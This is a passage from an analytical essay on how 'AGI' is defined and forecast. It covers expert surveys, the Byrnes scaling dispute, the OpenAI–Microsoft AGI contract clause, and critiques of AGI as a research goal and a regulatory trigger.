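The 2116 date is also less solid than it looks. People asked about fixed dates gave probabilities for at most 50 years ahead, and the researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and extended it. Every curve eventually reaches 100 percent, even for a respondent who thinks full automation may never happen.

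Averaging the curves can exaggerate small differences in opinion. Suppose 51 of 100 people are sure that full automation will come by 2050, and 49 are sure that it will come only after 2150. The average probability passes 50 percent by 2050. If two of the optimists change sides, it doesn't pass 50 percent until after 2150, which moves the headline date by more than a century.

So the survey is strong evidence that the way a question is asked can shift the forecast date by decades, but much weaker evidence that a difference in definition caused the shift.

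### Newer forecasts, with other definitions

Other surveys use the abbreviation HLMI for different things. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey in which it stood for human-level machine intelligence. Machines would reach this level when they could collectively do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, which is a much lower bar than having to do every task.

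AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 from forecasters who were asked when AI would beat people at every *cognitive* task. That is 17 years earlier than the AI researchers' date of 2047. Leaving out physical work probably accounts for part of the difference, but the forecasters were also a different group of people, and they answered a little over a year later, after further rapid progress. Nobody can tell from the two dates how much each factor contributed.

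Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, has several AGI questions with different criteria. AI Snake Oil notes that one, on "human-machine intelligence parity", depends on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Some of the others also require robotics, so a system could pass the exams years before it met their criteria.

According to Sarma and colleagues, the median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They warn that the site's criteria are easier to meet than many common definitions. Forecasting sites need criteria that somebody can check, and these tend to be narrower than the idea they stand for, which makes the dates earlier. But if the criteria stayed about the same, most of the 37-year shift must come from forecasters expecting faster progress.

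A vague question can cause confusion even when nobody uses the word AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel of AI experts descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each one as the best match. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) points out that the institute reported the answers as probabilities, including a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. But an expert who was certain of moderate progress might still expect 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid. The institute later corrected its wording.

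Forecasts can also be badly wrong when the event is clearly defined. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one set of the questions soon after the survey closed.

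Experts can also disagree widely about how likely a clear event is, such as AI solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a list of famous questions in mathematics. Sarma and colleagues report a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts thought AI had at least an 81 percent chance of solving one by 2040, while another quarter put the chance at 30 percent or less. The question did not depend on a disputed definition, so the experts were disagreeing about what AI would be able to do.

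### A real dispute with "AGI" removed

Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions cause "some, but not all" of the disagreement about AGI. They trace much of the rest to three questions. Will larger versions of current systems be enough, or does AI need a new approach? How quickly will very capable AI change the economy? And once AI reaches human level at important tasks, how quickly will it improve beyond that?

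The dispute between Byrnes and people who expect language models to scale all the way to superintelligence involves all three. He estimates in *Foom & Doom 1* that more than 95 percent of people working on AI safety and governance are on the other side. Without the word AGI, they still disagree about at least six things:

| Question | People who expect language models to scale | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
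| Will language models ever found a company and build it to $1 billion a year without human help? | Yes | No |
| How much computing will it take to train a system that can? | Giant data centers | Less than a thousandth of what language models used in 2022 |
| How much research separates the first impressive version from superintelligence? | Millions of person-years, in one well-known scenario | 0 to 30 person-years |
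| Who will discover the method? | Increasingly, AI systems | Mostly people, with AI as a research tool |
| How many groups could build it? | A handful of giant companies | Tens of thousands |
| How will it learn to control a new kind of robot? | AI will do the necessary robotics research | It will work it out for itself, improving within hours |

The middle column relies on Byrnes's account of his opponents, and many of them would qualify that account. The scenario in the third row is *AI 2027*, a detailed story about AI taking over AI research. It predicts much faster progress than most forecasters do.

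The first row passes Chalmers's test for being part of the original dispute. Byrnes would have to accept that language models could become AGI in his sense if he came to believe they would build such companies unaided, and most of his opponents would have to give up their view if they came to believe language models never would. The fifth row differs because the two sides could agree on how many groups will be able to build superintelligence and still disagree about whether language models are the way to do it.

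Most of this disagreement doesn't show in the dates they predict. Byrnes guessed in 2025 that his new kind of AI was probably 5 to 25 years away, or between 2030 and 2050. According to Sarma and colleagues, people who think scaling is enough expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Byrnes and one of these opponents could therefore both predict 2032, even though Byrnes would be expecting a sudden jump from a small group that nobody was watching, while his opponent would be expecting years of steadily improving products from a few companies that governments could watch.

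Short-term forecasts don't separate such camps very well either. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted AI's progress in 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. Accurately predicting next year's benchmark scores is therefore little evidence that somebody is right about the 2030s, so the two sides need to find events on which their predictions differ.

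Conditional questions can help show whether a dispute is about the definition or about forecasts. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked a small group of forecasters to suppose that AI matches top human researchers at various AI research tasks by 2027, and then to estimate the chance that AI progress becomes more than three times as fast. Two people might agree about when the first event will happen but disagree about whether the second will follow, and a question about the date of AGI would mix the two.

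### Disputes about words and values

Some disputes do disappear when people stop using the disputed word. If Nora and Felix gave the same date for every event in the grid, they would disagree only about which event to call AGI. Chalmers thinks people in this position should usually move on. He makes exceptions for words in laws and contracts, and for words such as "terrorism" whose associations affect how people respond. Both exceptions can apply to "AGI", since companies have written it into contracts and many people hear it as a warning.

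Other disputes continue under the ban but aren't about forecasts. Suppose Nora and Felix agree on every date, but she wants strict safety rules as soon as one system can do most desk tasks, and he wants to wait until machines are replacing large numbers of workers. She may be more worried about misuse, and he may care more about the medical discoveries that strict rules could delay. Sarma and colleagues similarly note that a government official and an investor could accept the same forecast and still weigh security against innovation differently.

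Chalmers's test can fail when a word is so basic that people can't state their disagreement without it. If a language had only one moral word, "good", banning it would stop people from stating a moral disagreement but wouldn't resolve it. The same may be true of "understand" in Searle's question about whether a machine understands anything. Searle and a critic could agree on everything a machine would ever do, which would leave them no forecast to argue about, but they might have no other word for their remaining disagreement.

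## Should contracts and research goals depend on the term?

As Chalmers allows, a dispute about a word can matter when the word is in a contract. OpenAI and Microsoft wrote "AGI" into their contract in 2019. For almost seven years, valuable rights and payments depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI.

### How OpenAI and Microsoft made the word binding

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI's announcement (2019) said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. It described an AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. The contract used a different definition, which became public in 2026 as evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract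 defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's Charter. A machine that beat ordinary workers at most jobs but was not a world expert could therefore have been AGI under the contract but not under the announcement.

According to OpenAI's account of its own structure, quoted in Fortune (2024), its board was to determine when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licenses did not cover such a system. A decision that OpenAI had attained AGI would have favored it over Microsoft, because OpenAI could have kept its most valuable system to itself.

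Microsoft may have accepted this because AGI seemed remote. In emails described by GeekWire, Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, wrote in early 2018 that he had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no immediate breakthrough in AGI. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, expected the money to come mainly from cloud computing.

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had added a financial condition (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Under this condition, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Accountants can add up past profits, but to judge this ability somebody would have had to estimate what a new system could earn, over how many years and against which competitors.

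This condition helped Microsoft by making it harder to justify an early claim that AGI had been reached. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's plans from early 2023 aimed for a $92 billion return on its investments. The threshold was about paying investors in full and had little to do with how a machine thinks or learns.

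OpenAI could still declare AGI alone, and Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried it would do so prematurely. The clause may also have discouraged research. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) cites a Wired report that people at OpenAI debated whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress could make it harder to declare AGI later.

Under new terms with Microsoft announced on October 28, 2025, OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). Less now depended on whether AGI had been reached, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even after AGI. But its exclusive rights would end with AGI, and its share of OpenAI's revenue would end once the panel verified it. So a finding of AGI would still benefit OpenAI and hurt Microsoft.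 OpenAI also controlled the timing, since the panel would act only after OpenAI declared AGI. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*, the companies didn't say who would be on the panel or what criteria it would use.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon. In a joint statement with Microsoft the same day, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been achieved were unchanged. The statement didn't include the definition, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was the Charter's wording, the $100 billion or both.

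The agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft apparently stopped depending on AGI on April 27. Under the amended terms announced by OpenAI (2026), OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total. Microsoft's license still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The companies can apply these terms by tracking only the date and the total paid.

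OpenAI got a cap on its payments to Microsoft and the freedom to sell through any cloud provider. Microsoft no longer had to give OpenAI 20 percent of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models, and no announcement about AGI could stop the payments it received from OpenAI. Brockman's claim in September that AGI had arrived therefore had no obvious effect on the contract, whereas a formal declaration a year earlier could have threatened Microsoft's income.

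Willison concludes that the clause is no longer in effect. Aguilera Briones is more cautious, because the published terms don't explain why the companies changed them or whether the panel still has a role. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* says the immediate cause of the change was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon. The episode therefore doesn't prove that a panel would have been unable to judge AGI, because no panel had to do so.

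Replacing AGI with dates also removes a safeguard. The 2019 arrangement let a nonprofit's board withhold an extremely capable system from a commercial partner. Under the new terms, if OpenAI releases such a system in 2028, Microsoft's license should cover it however dangerous it is. A contract could restore some of that protection by naming particular abilities and an outside party to test for them.

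Courts may not want to define AGI either. The Information reports that the term was central to Musk's case, in which he accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission. But the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told jurors the case wasn't technical and barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail.

### Essentially contested concepts

A better definition might have made the clause workable, but some words are hard to define in a way everyone accepts. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", which competent speakers go on disputing even when they agree on the facts. Democracy is a common example. Two people can agree about a country's elections, courts and newspapers and still disagree about whether it is a democracy, because one cares most about majority rule and the other about individual rights. Unlike the people arguing about James's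 squirrel, neither wants to give up the word, because calling a country democratic praises it.

In June 2026 Aguilera Briones argued that "general intelligence" has several of the same features. People use the term to evaluate as well as describe, they can weigh its many parts differently, and the rival sides know that others use it differently. Gallie also required the rivals to recognize a shared example, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI meets that condition. Human beings are the obvious candidate, but LeCun denies that people have general intelligence.

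If AGI is this kind of concept, better test results alone may never end the argument. That seems right for people who require a machine to understand in Searle's sense. It is less convincing for performance definitions, because a machine that beat everyone at everything would meet all of them. The parties to a contract only need to agree on a rule before they know the result, even if they disagree about what AGI truly means.

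### A procedure for judging claims

Aguilera Briones offers a procedure for checking whether a definition could settle a public claim that AGI has arrived. An evaluator rates the definition low, partial or high on five criteria and gives a written reason for each rating. The evaluator separately records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who can change the rules. The procedure gives no total score because that would hide the disagreements. The Charter's definition, which the 2019 contract used, gets "partial" on all five criteria.

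Suppose the company behind Clerk, the imaginary office assistant, announces that Clerk is AGI because it is "better than people at most office tasks". After complaints, the company publishes a stricter definition before testing Clerk again. The ratings below come from applying the procedure to both definitions.

| Criterion | First version | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Clear test | Partial: no task list or scoring rule | High: 100 published tasks, 51 needed |
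| Breadth | Low: the company can pick tasks after seeing the results | High: tasks from many fields, fixed in advance |
| Position on autonomy | Low: not mentioned | High: following instructions is enough |
| Comparison group | Low: "people" could mean anyone | High: the median adult |
| Stability over time | Low: the list can change at any time | High: numbered versions, with changes affecting only later tests |

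Clerk beat the median adult on 88 of the 100 tasks in the earlier example, so it is AGI under the stricter version. If the company had instead chosen the median adult *with the relevant skill*, the definition would get the same five ratings, but Clerk would fail with 43. The procedure can show that a claim is clear enough to judge, but it can't determine which of two clear definitions to use when they lead to opposite verdicts. Aguilera Briones accepts this and wants people to make that choice openly and disclose their interests. Clerk's maker, for example, has an interest in using the first comparison group because Clerk then qualifies as AGI.

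The procedure itself needs testing. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, so other evaluators might give different ratings.

Aguilera Briones is also concerned about countries that adopt definitions written elsewhere. Nineteen Latin American countries produce about 6.6 percent of the world's output but receive about 1.12 percent of global AI investment. OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate their definition when it stopped suiting them, but a government that had copied it into law would have had no say. Such a government should be able to dispute a definition it adopts and refuse later changes, though it needn't write its own.

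### Is AGI a good goal for research?

A research goal can be vaguer than a contract because it only has to lead people toward useful work, not settle whether it has been met. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that AGI fails to do even this. They use "north-star goal" to mean a single distant aim that guides the whole field.

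Their first complaint is that the shared word makes researchers seem to agree on a goal when they don't. They also think the word encourages bad science, because researchers can present almost any result as progress if nobody says in advance what would count as failure. For example, they criticize the claim that a model's ability to link objects to their visual context was a sign of "imagination".

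Making AGI the goal also obscures choices about values. Which abilities matter most is partly a political and ethical question, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think formulas such as Legg and Hutter's reduce it to a purely technical one. Which research goals succeed can then depend on money and luck. These critics doubt that even Chollet's ARC tests do more good than harm, since publicity encourages companies to chase the top score.

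"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" calls it "generality debt" when people put off hard decisions by promising that a system will be general. Engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it. If a company says its system works everywhere, nobody knows which conditions to test. Hospitals have no way to check whether a model has brought AGI closer, though they can check whether it misses fewer tumors than their doctors do.

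The critics' last complaint is that a few large companies set the direction of research because pursuing AGI takes so much computing, while experts in other fields and the people affected have little say. They want many specific goals, with more people involved in choosing them.

They also consider two arguments for keeping AGI as a shared goal. The first is that a careful definition might avoid most of these problems, and they credit Morris and colleagues with separating several disagreements that earlier definitions had mixed together. The second is that a field sometimes needs a common goal, as countries do when they respond to climate change. They accept this, but reply that people usually want AGI as a goal because it is a single vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think the word has attracted too much hype for any definition to make it useful.

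The other side has a better argument from the history of AI. Researchers pursued general systems for years without agreeing on a definition, and language models later did work that Drexler had expected separate systems to do. If researchers had pursued only specific goals, they might have built those separate systems and missed the general one. The critics could answer that engineers made progress by working on a precise task, predicting the next token, rather than by aiming at AGI.

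A vague ambition can motivate people to attempt something broad, but each experiment still needs a goal that it could fail to reach. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings" if the field must have one overall aim. That is a better aim than AGI, but it is even vaguer, so it needs specific goals just as much.

### What could replace the word?

Sam Altman's remarks show how hard the term is to give up. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. That summer, Goldman reports, he called it "not a super-useful term". Within months, though, OpenAI had signed the agreement that provides for the expert panel. In 2026 he again dismissed the term while suggesting that AGI had more or less arrived.

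Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman that Altman was playing down the term to avoid regulation. He compared this to a cocaine salesman saying it's unclear whether cocaine is really a drug. Playing down the term would work best against a law that applied only to "AGI". It wouldn't exempt a company from the EU's rules for general-purpose models, which don't depend on that word.

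Several other terms could do some of the same work:

| Term | What it fixes | What it leaves vague |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI | A very high level of ability across many fields | Which fields count, and how to test them |
| Transformative AI | The size of the effect on the economy or society | Which abilities would cause it, and when to act |
| AI that does AI research unaided | One field, with no human help | How good the research must be, and who chooses the questions |
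| Named dangerous capabilities | A particular harm, such as making a pathogen | How much help counts, and any danger not on the list |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dislikes the term "AGI" and prefers "powerful AI". "Powerful AI" avoids some of the associations of "AGI", but a contract that used it would need the same details about tasks, people and scores. "Transformative AI" suits an economist studying growth, but it makes a poor trigger for safety rules because nobody can confirm the transformation until it has happened.

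Automating AI research is a narrower goal, but it can still be vague. The Decoder reports that Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, want a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and say they will "define what that means" at that point. If they choose the standard after seeing the system, they can easily pick one that it meets. This goal would get a low rating on Aguilera Briones's stability criterion.

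Named dangerous capabilities are the best of these for safety rules, because testers can look for them before a release. OpenAI and Anthropic already use capability thresholds to decide when to restrict a model. But Aguilera Briones notes that both companies write their own thresholds and decide whether a model has crossed them. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision with advice from an internal safety group. Anthropic publishes risk reports and a record of changes to its policy, and says it wants independent outside review.

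A safety threshold can also tolerate more false alarms than a contract. If testers wrongly conclude that a model could help someone make a pathogen, the developer may delay the model's release by a few months. If an expert panel had wrongly verified AGI under the 2025 agreement, Microsoft would have lost its share of OpenAI's revenue.
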